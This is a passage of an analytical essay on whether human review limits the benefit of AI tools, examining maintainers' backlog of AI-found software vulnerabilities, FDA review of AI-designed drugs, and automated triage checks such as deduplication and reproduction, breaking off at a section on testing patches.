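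The larger count also weakens Garrity's claim that fixes have "stalled". The ledger gained only 15 fixes between his September and November analyses. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 421 patched findings on the dashboard in September, and that count grew by 208 in roughly two months. Since May, maintainers have produced about three or four patches a day, without any obvious slowdown.

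Over the same two months, reported findings in the ledger more than doubled, from 2,298 to 5,083, while patches on the dashboard rose by about half. Many of the new reports were too recent for anyone to have fixed them. Still, if maintainers were working near their limit, the queue model would predict a steady flow of patches and a growing backlog of reports.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. When Anthropic learns that a flaw was already known, it can withdraw the entry instead. The jump in duplicates, from two to over 1,600, is therefore weak evidence for Garrity's view that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. The duplicates were still a problem for maintainers, because Anthropic found that it had reported many of them, sending maintainers the same flaw more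 than once.

Anthropic's headline accuracy rate also means less than it appears to. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they count a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. They had reviewed only 17% of the findings, giving priority to serious ones, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

### Few known attacks

Garrity has found 442 CVEs that he can attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026. VulnCheck knows of attacks on two of the 442. One is a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that lets an attacker read the site's database without logging in.

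The sceptics' strongest argument from these numbers is that the 442 findings should be among Anthropic's most important. They passed triage, someone judged them worth a CVE, and attackers could read about them. If attackers have used fewer than one in 200, they probably have even less interest in the thousands of findings that got no CVE. Reviewers who work through the whole list will then spend nearly all their time on flaws that would never have hurt anyone. Defenders would gain more from knowing which few flaws attackers will want to use.

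The severity ratings support part of the sceptics' case. In Garrity's September analysis of findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The curl team's verdicts on OSS Scanner show the same tendency. On 9 November, VulnCheck counted six confirmed vulnerabilities, all rated LOW, among the 34 reports curl had published by then, with nine still awaiting assessment. After the team had judged all 45, five were confirmed.

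The security firms that review findings for Anthropic gave the same severity rating as Claude to 88% of 1,868 findings. They rated 76% of the findings high or critical, while Claude rated 77% that way. The firms are supposed to take each project's own rules into account, but maintainers know better how people use the software, so the maintainers' lower ratings deserve more weight.

Yet even the maintainers rated about half of those findings high or critical, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most are trivial. The real share is probably lower, though, because a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, and a maintainer who dismisses a report has no reason to publish an advisory.

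Any rough estimate of how many findings attackers will exploit depends heavily on the assumed rate. If attackers eventually exploited the 4,866 reported but unfixed findings at the rate VulnCheck has seen so far, 2 in 442, they would use about 22. At the 5% or 6% that Michael Daniel gives as the historical rate for vulnerabilities in general, they would use about 240 to 290. Both estimates are too high if maintainers would reject many of the reports. But even one exploited flaw in a library such as OpenSSL could do more damage than dozens in software few people run.

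Even if the sceptics are right that most findings are not urgent, maintainers can still have too many reports to review. Garrity himself writes that validating, coordinating and fixing these flaws still takes human triage. If only 22 of 4,866 reports matter, someone has to find those 22, and the other 4,844 make that take longer. Garrity's evidence bears on how much safer users would be if the backlog disappeared, not on how much work it creates for maintainers.

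### What outsiders cannot check

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries and accepted that some were dangerous, but thought it strange that almost none had a patch. He saw "something fishy about the data" and complained that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do.

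The ledger resolves only part of this complaint. Outsiders can use a hash to confirm that Anthropic recorded a particular finding and hasn't changed it since, but not to tell whether the flaw is real or dangerous. Anthropic names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes. It has a good reason to wait, since publishing the details of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Until then, nobody outside can examine most of the backlog, so neither the sceptics nor Anthropic can prove how serious it is.

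Outside researchers should soon be able to judge a set of supposedly serious flaws for themselves. Some high- and critical-severity flaws have passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) gives maintainers of the affected software 30 more days, after which Anthropic will start publishing the reports in January 2027. If attackers show no interest in these flaws either, the sceptics' case will be much stronger.

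### Why the attacks may still come

Two known attacks in 442 CVEs is a low rate, but attackers have not had long to use these flaws. In April, VulnCheck found only 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, so about nine-tenths of the 442 entered its count in the following seven months. The count of two also leaves out unnoticed attacks and attacks on flaws that don't yet have a CVE.

A more serious problem is that the past rate reflects what attackers could do with past tools. When finding a flaw took weeks of skilled work, a defender who found one could probably keep it secret for months. Anthropic says defenders can no longer safely assume this, because a bug that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone running another. It reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure.

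The effect could be large. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone else finds a given flaw, the flaw has an 86% chance of staying private for three months. At 20% a month, that chance falls to 51%. The same backlog is therefore fairly safe at the lower rate but risky at the higher one.

Some cases of rediscovery are confirmed. Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, according to VulnCheck, the company AISLE had discovered an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived. Defenders made these discoveries, but an attacker with a similar tool could have made them too and would not have told the maintainers.

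Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, also says that a vulnerability reported now carries a "much higher immediate risk" than one reported last year, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. The team argues that a flaw's severity has no effect on how likely attackers are to find it, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports. If so, a flaw with a low severity rating can be expected to do less damage, but is no more likely to stay hidden than a severe one.

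Anthropic and Project Zero are both shortening their deadlines for publishing flaws. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut the deadline from 90 days to 30 for those of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. Project Zero will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

These deadlines can make a non-urgent flaw urgent. Once the deadline passes, an attacker who would never have looked for the flaw can read about it, so the maintainer has to deal with it by then. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that, under Project Zero's policy, maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic's new deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. The company also says it will agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

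### The queue before the maintainers

Like maintainers, professional reviewers cannot keep up. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) shows that Anthropic had reviewed only about a fifth of its candidate vulnerabilities by 8 October. The reviewers work at paid security firms, so volunteers' lack of time cannot explain the delay.

According to the dashboard, the firms' total of reviewed findings rose from 1,900 on 22 May to 6,376 on 2 November, or by about 27 a day. The number of candidates rose from 23,019 to 37,966, or by about 91 a day, so *a* in the queue model was more than three times *m*. If the models had stopped on 2 November, the firms would have needed just over three years to clear the remaining 31,590 at about 27 a day.

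Many of those candidates would turn out to be duplicates or minor bugs, because Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspicion that Claude produces. But the firms had also confirmed 6,009 findings as real, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers by this route. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known. Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many of the rest.

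A sceptic could reply that Anthropic chose how much capacity to buy. It had six outside firms in May and still had six in November. If the company believed thousands of dangerous flaws were waiting, it could have tried to hire more. There may be too few qualified people available, or extra reviewers might only have sent more reports to maintainers who were already asking Anthropic to slow down, but the figures are not enough to tell which.

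Anthropic began to send more findings straight to maintainers without an independent check. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings had gone out this way. Any eligible project can sign up for OSS Scanner to receive unchecked findings, although Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports.

Before the launch, penetration testers (people who break into systems with the owner's permission) checked 97 high and critical findings from an early version of the scanner. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation said Anthropic's unreviewed reports were as good as those people send, and sometimes better, and that a working exploit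 lets an engineer verify the flaw immediately. The testers' results are much better than curl's, but they cover only findings the scanner had rated high or critical, and curl's batch contained none of those.

### What Mozilla's fixes show

If a shortage of reviewers is holding back fixes, a well-staffed team should do better with the same tools. Mozilla appears to have done so. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. The maintainers of the 281 open-source projects had patched 97 vulnerabilities in total.

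Other organisations with paid engineers also moved quickly. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic thinks they were faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers working through coordinated disclosure.

Mozilla's result is evidence against the idea that these tools mostly produce junk, because its engineers thought hundreds of the findings justified changing Firefox. The result also shows that people can work through a large number of AI findings when the project has the right staff and processes.

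Mozilla's case does not show that the number of reviewers made the difference. Mozilla ran the model on its own code, so no outsider had to write a report, find the right person to send it to and wait for an answer. Its engineers already knew the code and could decide when to run another scan. A volunteer project that gained two reviewers would still lack these advantages.

The count of 271 also includes only successes. To estimate Mozilla's review capacity, we would need to know how many findings its engineers rejected and how many hours they spent. A better test would follow one project before and after it hired reviewers, with a similar flow of reports in both periods. Even a perfect measure of Mozilla's speed would not answer the sceptics' question, because a team with enough engineers may fix many flaws that no attacker would have used.

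Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to survey figures in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. We cannot tell from this count how many of the flaws the partners fixed or how many might have interested attackers.

In March, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others announced $12.5 million in grants to help open-source projects with triage and repair, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. At the $150,000 salary that Contrast Security assumed, this would pay 83 engineers for a year, but by November Glasswing alone had sent reports to 680 projects.

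### Between a fix and its installation

Anthropic counts a finding as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, and warns that this does not mean many users have installed it. For software such as curl, others still have work to do after the release. A distributor adapts the fix to the older versions it supports, then builds and tests new packages. A company tests the update on its own systems and schedules a restart. The maker of a television or a router has to include the fix in a device update, and the owner has to install it.

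A larger security team at curl would not have helped the Debian users whose versions still contained a known curl flaw, because they were not waiting for a maintainer to triage a report.

Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview. Suppose a company installs updates once a quarter. A fix would then wait about 45 days on average for the next update, leaving the company's systems vulnerable for about 59 days after the flaw was reported. If more reviewers halved the patching time, this would fall to about 52 days. If the company instead updated monthly, it would fall to about 29 days, even if patching still took two weeks.

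More triage could slow this last stage, because somebody downstream has to test every extra fix. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security equipment, had over five times as many patches as usual in the release that followed its work with Mythos Preview. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says security teams are "well past the point of being able to 'patch faster'".

The new disclosure rules also leave less time for installation. Project Zero used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it, but now publishes after 90 days regardless. If a vendor releases its patch on day 85, users have five days to install it. Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. Among companies that update quarterly at evenly spread times, half would still be without the patch after 45 days and two-thirds after 30. Anthropic will negotiate longer timelines for software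 that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

Companies can also protect themselves without relying on a particular patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed logs that help defenders notice an intruder. These measures can limit the damage from some flaws that nobody has reviewed yet or whose fixes nobody has installed.

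## Whether regulators limit AI-designed drugs

A drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, whereas a company that can't wait for curl's maintainers can patch its own copy of the code. Drug regulation therefore seems an obvious place to look for human review limiting defense. AI tools can now propose a drug candidate in months, but a few thousand government employees still have to judge the evidence for every new medicine.

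So far, however, the wait for these reviewers has been short compared with the years of testing in people that come first.

### What a drug regulator reviews

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) reviews most of them, and its Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) reviews vaccines, gene therapies and similar products. Before testing a drug in people, a company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results, manufacturing method and trial plan. It may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

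Human trials usually run in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A company can ask FDA reviewers whether its next trial would produce acceptable evidence. Bad advice can delay a drug by years, because the company may learn only at the end that it ran the wrong trial.

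If the trials succeed, the company files a marketing application. FDA doctors, statisticians, toxicologists and chemists check the data, the proposed label and the manufacturing. For a novel drug, the FDA aims to decide within 12 months of receiving the application, or within eight under priority review, which is for drugs that could significantly improve on existing treatments. It may extend the deadline by three months if the company submits a major amendment, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*.

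The FDA commits to these goals in return for fees that help pay for the reviews. According to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, the current agreement expires on 30 September 2027, and Congress has to renew it.

Many applications fail the first time. In the first round of review, the FDA approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard ones filed in fiscal year 2024, according to preliminary figures. If a company resubmits an application with significant new data, the FDA aims to review it within another six months. A standard application that fails once can therefore need 18 months of review, plus the time the company takes to fix the problem.

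In the European Union, a scientific committee at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has long had up to 210 days to assess an application. The clock stops while the company answers questions, so the process often takes a year or more. The European Commission then makes the formal decision. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the EMA recommended 38 novel drugs in 2025, while the FDA approved 46. Companies can apply to both agencies at once, so a delay at one need not keep a drug off the other's market.

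### Where the years go

Federal officials say a new drug typically takes 10 to 12 years to develop, according to KIRO 7's *Federal officials want to cut down drug trial times*. A standard 12-month review is 8% to 10% of that time, and an eight-month priority review is about 6% to 7%.

To see how much faster design could help, suppose a drug project takes 11 years, with four for discovery and animal testing, six for human trials and one for the FDA's review. The split between laboratory work and trials is an assumption. Now suppose AI cuts discovery and animal testing to six months, which is generous because researchers still have to test the candidate's safety in animals.

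| Scenario | Laboratory | Trials | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 48 months | 72 months | 12 months | 132 months |
| AI design | 6 | 72 | 12 | 90 |
| AI design, two-month review | 6 | 72 | 2 | 80 |
| AI design, trials half as long | 6 | 36 | 12 | 54 |

As Amdahl's law predicts, making the laboratory stage eight times faster makes the whole project only about 1.5 times faster. Trials then take 80% of the project's time and the review takes 13%. Cutting the review to two months would save ten months, while halving the length of the trials would save three years.

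The federal officials also say that about 45% of development is "dead time", largely because of paperwork and other administrative tasks. That is about five years of an 11-year project. Even if the entire one-year review were dead time, about four years would have to come from other parts of development. The officials gave the 45% figure while promoting a plan to reduce the waiting, and it is unclear exactly what they counted.

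Some of that waiting does involve the regulator. In an ordinary early trial, hospitals send their data to the company, which analyses it and submits it to the regulator in batches. This can delay regulatory action by years, according to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts*. In April 2026 the FDA announced two cancer trials, run by AstraZeneca and Amgen, in which agency scientists can see results as they emerge. Kimberly Chew, a regulatory lawyer, worries that companies will upload miscoded data before anyone catches the errors.

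The table covers only a successful drug, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI produced better candidates and doubled the success rate to two in ten, companies would need half as many trial programmes for each approved drug. That could matter more than designing each candidate faster, but showing whether AI has this effect will take many completed trials.

### How far AI-designed drugs have come

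Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has a strong claim to being an AI-designed drug. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which lung scarring makes breathing steadily harder. According to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one of its AI systems identified the protein TNIK as the target, and another generated and refined the molecule that blocks it. Zuojun Xu, who leads the phase 3 trial, says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

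The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients in China. Researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 17 or 18, which took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, as Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports.

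A difference of almost 119 millilitres is encouraging, because existing drugs can slow the disease but usually don't stop it. But the comparison included only about 35 people over three months, in a trial designed mainly to test safety. The researchers said the drug needed larger and longer trials.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in the phase 3 trial received a dose in September. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and give them rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions", which would mean late 2029 or 2030. A regulator could shorten only the last part of this wait, because the hospitals first have to find the patients and then give each one the drug or placebo for a year. Since the trial is in China, the FDA may not be the first agency to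 judge the results.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is further along. Takeda ran two phase 3 trials with a combined 1,801 patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. Takeda says about 70% of the patients who took the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The FDA has accepted the application for priority review and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027. The EMA is reviewing it too.

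A third phase 3 trial compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu, a rival pill. Zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in over 35% of patients, more than 2.5 times as many as Sotyktu did, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

"AI-designed" is a looser description of zasocitinib than of rentosertib. Nimbus Therapeutics, which sold zasocitinib to Takeda for $4 billion upfront, developed it with Schrödinger, a company whose software relies heavily on physics simulations to predict how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. Computers helped design a better molecule for a protein that researchers already understood, TYK2, which Sotyktu also blocks. Insilico calls rentosertib's phase 3 trial the first for a drug from generative AI. Whether zasocitinib reached that milestone earlier depends on whether only generative AI counts.

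Other candidates are much further from approval. By April 2026, regulators had cleared 13 of Insilico's AI-derived programmes to begin human trials, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026). The thirteenth was an inhaled version of rentosertib, so the count includes more than one form of the same drug.

### No sign yet of a flood

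There is no good evidence so far that AI has increased the number of marketing applications. FDA officials said in June 2026 that more submissions were using both AI and data from ordinary medical care, according to RAPS's *DIA*, a conference report from a society for regulatory professionals. This could happen without a rise in total submissions, because a company can use AI to analyse a trial of a drug that chemists designed by hand.

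Approvals have not risen either. The FDA approved fewer novel drugs in 2025 than in 2023 or 2024, according to *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, in which the consultancy The FDA Group summarizes reporting by Endpoints News.

A surge in applications to approve AI-designed drugs would be surprising this soon. If AI designed a drug in 2024 and trials took six years, the FDA would receive the application around 2031. An increase in AI-designed candidates should first appear as more requests for advice and for permission to begin human trials.

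Applying to the FDA is also expensive. Unlike someone who sends curl an unchecked report, a drug applicant has to pay for years of trials and then, in most cases, an FDA fee of more than $4 million. Few companies would spend that much on a candidate they had no reason to believe in. Trials also eliminate most bad candidates before anyone reviews a marketing application, whereas curl's volunteers have to do much of this filtering themselves.

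### Fewer reviewers, but few missed deadlines

The FDA lost many of its reviewers and support staff before any surge in AI-designed drugs arrived. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, its drug center (CDER) lost a net 1,093 employees and its biologics center (CBER) lost 224, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*. Steven Grossman, who writes the FDA Matters blog, put their combined workforce at about 6,100, down from 7,400 a year earlier. He calculated that the remaining employees would have to be 20% more productive to do the same work, and said this would take several years, if it was possible at all.

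The agency has struggled to replace them. By the end of September 2026, CDER had gained a net ten employees and CBER had lost another 36 (BioSpace, *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*). In November, the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

The simple queue model would predict serious delays. If the staff had been working at 75% of capacity, losing 18% of them would raise the load to 91% and more than triple the mean time to completion.

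The FDA reviewed new drug applications mostly on time in 2025. RAPS quoted the head of the Office of New Drugs, part of the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), as saying that CDER met its review goals 96% of the time that year. Endpoints examined 53 novel drugs that the FDA approved in 2025 and found only two whose review took more than 12 months after the agency accepted the application. In both cases, the FDA had extended the review to assess new data.

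The model fails here partly because it treats all work alike. The FDA publishes how often it meets its deadlines for marketing applications, so managers have a reason to protect those reviews and let other work slip. Its advice to companies seems to have slipped in this way. In BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), eight leaders of companies and institutions said staff departures were slowing the FDA's contact with companies and worsening its guidance on early and mid-stage drugs. Most of BioCentury's sources wanted to remain anonymous, and companies have an interest in faster service, but the approval statistics largely leave out this work.

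Final reviews also show some signs of strain. RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, found that the FDA completed 78% of drug approvals on time in the second half of 2025, compared with a historical 85–90%. Its analysts blamed staff shortages. Their figure is lower than CDER's partly because it also includes new uses and other changes to drugs already on the market.

An extension can also hide a delay, because a decision by the new date still counts as on time. In April 2026 the FDA added three months to its review of Savara's drug for a rare lung disease, after treating the company's answers to the agency's questions as a major amendment. The agency then missed the new date, 22 November, without setting another. Analysts at Jefferies suspected "bandwidth issues" but said missed dates were rare, according to BioSpace's *FDA will miss rare decision deadline for Savara candidate after three-month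 delay*.

Some delays had more to do with who ran the FDA than with how many people worked there. At least ten people held the top posts at CDER and CBER between the start of 2025 and May 2026. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, then head of CBER, signed a letter refusing to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. The FDA approved the vaccine in August, after he had left. That month it also approved a melanoma therapy from Replimune that it had rejected twice during his tenure.

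The FDA also tried to speed up selected reviews. In 2025, Marty Makary, then its commissioner, launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which aimed for decisions in one to two months. The agency quietly shelved the controversial pilot in November 2026, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

A two-month review would shorten the 90-month project in the table by ten months, or 11%. This could matter a great deal to a patient who needs the drug during that time. But vouchers don't add reviewers, so unless the FDA has staff to spare, those who rush one drug through have less time for the others.

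### The FDA's own AI tools

The FDA has tried to increase its review capacity with AI. In 2025 it introduced Elsa, a language model that helps employees write and summarise reports. That December it announced plans for agentic AI, which can carry out several steps towards a goal, to support inspections, administrative work and reviews of products before approval. The number of AI uses that the agency reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center study cited in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

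By the FDA's description, these tools have limited roles. Elsa can summarise a safety report, but an FDA official still signs the approval letter. In July 2025, current and former FDA officials told CNN that Elsa had invented studies. The tool may save little time if reviewers have to look up every citation. If automation bias leads them to skip this step, an invented study could influence a decision.

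If the tools work well, they will probably do more to help a smaller staff keep its deadlines than to bring drugs to patients much sooner. If they cut a standard review by a quarter, the project in the table would take 87 months instead of 90. Cutting labour by a quarter would more than make up for the staff that CDER and CBER lost in 2025, as long as the saving applied to all of their work and the tools did not create much extra checking.

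It is uncertain how quickly the FDA will expand these tools. Makary had left by late July 2026, as had the agency's chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer. In September the FDA made Jared Seehafer its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order directed federal agencies to use that term (FDA, 2026).

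### Judging evidence that comes from AI

An AI-designed drug does not need a special kind of review. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on using AI to support decisions about drugs excludes drug discovery. Reviewers can judge whether patients breathe better on rentosertib than on a placebo without knowing why a model proposed the drug's structure.

The draft covers AI that produces or analyses evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company would define the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role. The company would next assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. It would then plan and run tests suited to that risk, document the results and decide whether the model is good enough for its role.

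In one example in the draft, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which patients are at low risk and can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. Using the model this way is high-risk because its prediction alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone. A company would need much less evidence for a model whose results staff always check with an independent test.

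This kind of AI could add to reviewers' work, because they have to judge the model as well as the drug. Finalizing the guidance could save companies and reviewers time by making clear what evidence companies should submit. As late as July 2026, Bilodeau reported worries that the changes in leadership would hamper clear guidance on AI.

The FDA already holds people responsible for what their tools produce. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. Inspectors found that the company had not properly validated its manufacturing process. Its representatives allegedly said they hadn't known about the validation requirement because the AI had not flagged it.

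### Whether review could become the limit

Those who expect a shortage of reviewers can point to the staff losses, RBC's lower on-time rate and the complaints about slow advice. Better AI would strengthen their case. If it doubled the share of drugs that succeed in trials, companies could file about twice as many applications for novel drugs from the same number of trials. In 2025 that would have meant roughly 90 approvals instead of 46, and the FDA would have had to handle them with almost a fifth fewer staff.

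The case for trials and biology as the main limit is that learning what a drug does in the body takes time. Nobody can know whether rentosertib protects the lungs for a year without treating patients for a year. Much of the recent policy effort has also gone into trials, including the FDA's real-time trials and Operation Trialblazer, the US health department's plan to speed up drug research. That plan would not remove the "self-inflicted" delays in US drug development, according to *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026).

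For now the second view fits the evidence better. In the 90-month project, trials take six times as long as the review, and the FDA still makes most of its decisions on time. But faster trials would make reviewers matter more. If trials took half as long, a one-year review would take up 22% of the project instead of 13%. A shortage of advice could also cause trouble much sooner than a shortage of people to judge finished applications, because AI-designed drugs need advice years before approval.

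### Why drug review differs from software review

Drug applicants have to wait for the FDA's decision, which gives the agency protection that curl lacks. It can reject a weak application without worrying that the company will sell the drug in the United States anyway. It can also charge applicants, so its fee income rises when more companies apply, while curl's maintainers receive nothing for reading a report. However, the fees did not protect the FDA from the government's staff cuts, and companies that had paid for a review could not take their applications to another US agency.

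Mistakes are also harder to undo. Curl's maintainers can reverse a bad patch in the next release, although some users will install the correction late, whereas withdrawing a harmful drug does not undo the harm to people who have already taken it. Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on the condition that its maker run another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023.

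A wrong rejection can do harm too. When curl's maintainers dismiss a real vulnerability, the reporter can publish the details and let others check. A company can publish its trial results after a rejection, but patients still can't buy the drug, and another trial may take years. Replimune got its approval after two rejections, and some patients with advanced melanoma may have died while waiting.

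## The case for automated checks that leave decisions to people

A drug company gathers the evidence before an FDA reviewer judges it, but a curl maintainer often has to do both jobs.

Supporters of bounded tools want software to gather evidence about each report. Before anyone reads the report, a tool could search for duplicates, run the reproducer, check whether an attacker could reach the fault, suggest a severity and test any proposed patch. A maintainer would start from the results and still decide what counts as a vulnerability and what goes into the code. Elastic's triage system already combines several of these checks.

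### Removing duplicates

Linus Torvalds blames the state of the Linux security list on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. A tool can recognise many of these duplicates from how the program fails. A crashing program can print a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running, and two reports with the same trace probably describe the same bug.

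All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge compared crashes in similar ways. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the finalists' code and results, describes a contest program with five separate memory errors on different lines of a single function. Systems that grouped crashes by function counted these as one bug. A maintainer who trusted such a tool could close four real reports as duplicates.

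Checking a report against public records has a different weakness, because projects often fix security flaws without announcing them or assigning a CVE. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model that has read the old code changes can report one of these flaws as new, and that a search of published vulnerabilities will not show it was already fixed.

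Even so, this check could save a lot of time. More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's November ledger were duplicates. If a fifth of all reports are duplicates and take as long to read as the rest, removing them would cut a reviewer's load in the queue model from 90% to 72%. The mean time to completion would fall from ten days to under four.

### Running the reproducer

The tool builds the program on an isolated machine, runs the reproducer and records what happens. If the reported fault appears, it exists in that version with those settings. The maintainer doesn't have to trust the reporter and can move on to deciding whether the fault matters. The curl report with the made-up debugger session would have failed this check within minutes.

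A run that fails to reproduce a bug is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because the test may be at fault. One bug in the AI Cyber Challenge crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some competing systems tried it once and threw away a valid result. Another bug, an arithmetic overflow, showed up only with a particular error detector switched on, and only one team's system handled it.

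The contest also asked the systems to judge 13 warnings from code scanners, eight valid and five false. Systems that relied on finding an input that triggered the bug could confirm a warning but not reject one. Systems that let a language model decide could do both but made more mistakes, and the best of them got 10 of the 13 right.

The labour that reproduction saves depends on what is wrong with the reports. It would have saved curl's team many hours during the flood of invented reports. It would have saved much less time on the 45 reports from OSS Scanner, since at most four of them could have failed the check.

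### Finding out whether an attacker can reach the fault

A real fault is harmless to users if no attacker can reach it. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (Ni, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. Its simplest example is a search function that adds the user's words to a system command. An attacker who can choose those words can add a second command, and the computer will run it.

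The researchers used a tool that follows data from a package's public functions to dangerous operations, then tries to build a working exploit. It flagged 1,883 packages and built exploits for 644. Two of the researchers examined the other 1,239 by hand and judged 606 of them exploitable. The tool therefore built exploits for only about half of the exploitable packages it flagged, so its failure to build one is a poor reason to dismiss a report.

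Ni and colleagues then trained a language model to sort the reports that the tool couldn't confirm. They set it to catch 90% of the exploitable ones and tested it on 119 reports it had not seen. It left 74 for people to read, a 38% reduction. Going by the published counts, the model removed about 39 of 52 harmless reports and wrongly removed about 6 of 67 exploitable ones. In a project where most reports are harmless, a filter this accurate would save more reading and miss fewer exploitable reports.

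A working exploit does not by itself prove that a program has a vulnerability. As Ni and colleagues note, someone still has to compare the exploit with the program's threat model, which sets out who the attackers are and what the program promises to protect. They assumed that an attacker could send anything to any public function of a package. But some packages are meant to run commands for trusted users, and an exploit that runs a command through one of them would only show that the package works as intended.

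### Ranking by severity

A tool can use the results so far to estimate how severe a flaw is. Reviewers can use that estimate to decide what to read next, though it doesn't prove anything new about the flaw.

Ranking also leaves the total amount of work unchanged. Suppose one in ten of the reports sent to the reviewer at 90% load is urgent. If the reviewer always picks an urgent report next after finishing the one in hand, urgent reports take about two days on average and the others about eleven, but the average over all reports is still ten days.

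A project with a few dangerous flaws in a long queue benefits from handling those few in two days instead of ten. But the benefit shrinks if the tool marks too many reports urgent. If it marks nine in ten, the urgent ones take almost six days. This is a realistic worry, because Claude's ratings were much higher than the maintainers' in Garrity's September comparison.

### Testing a patch

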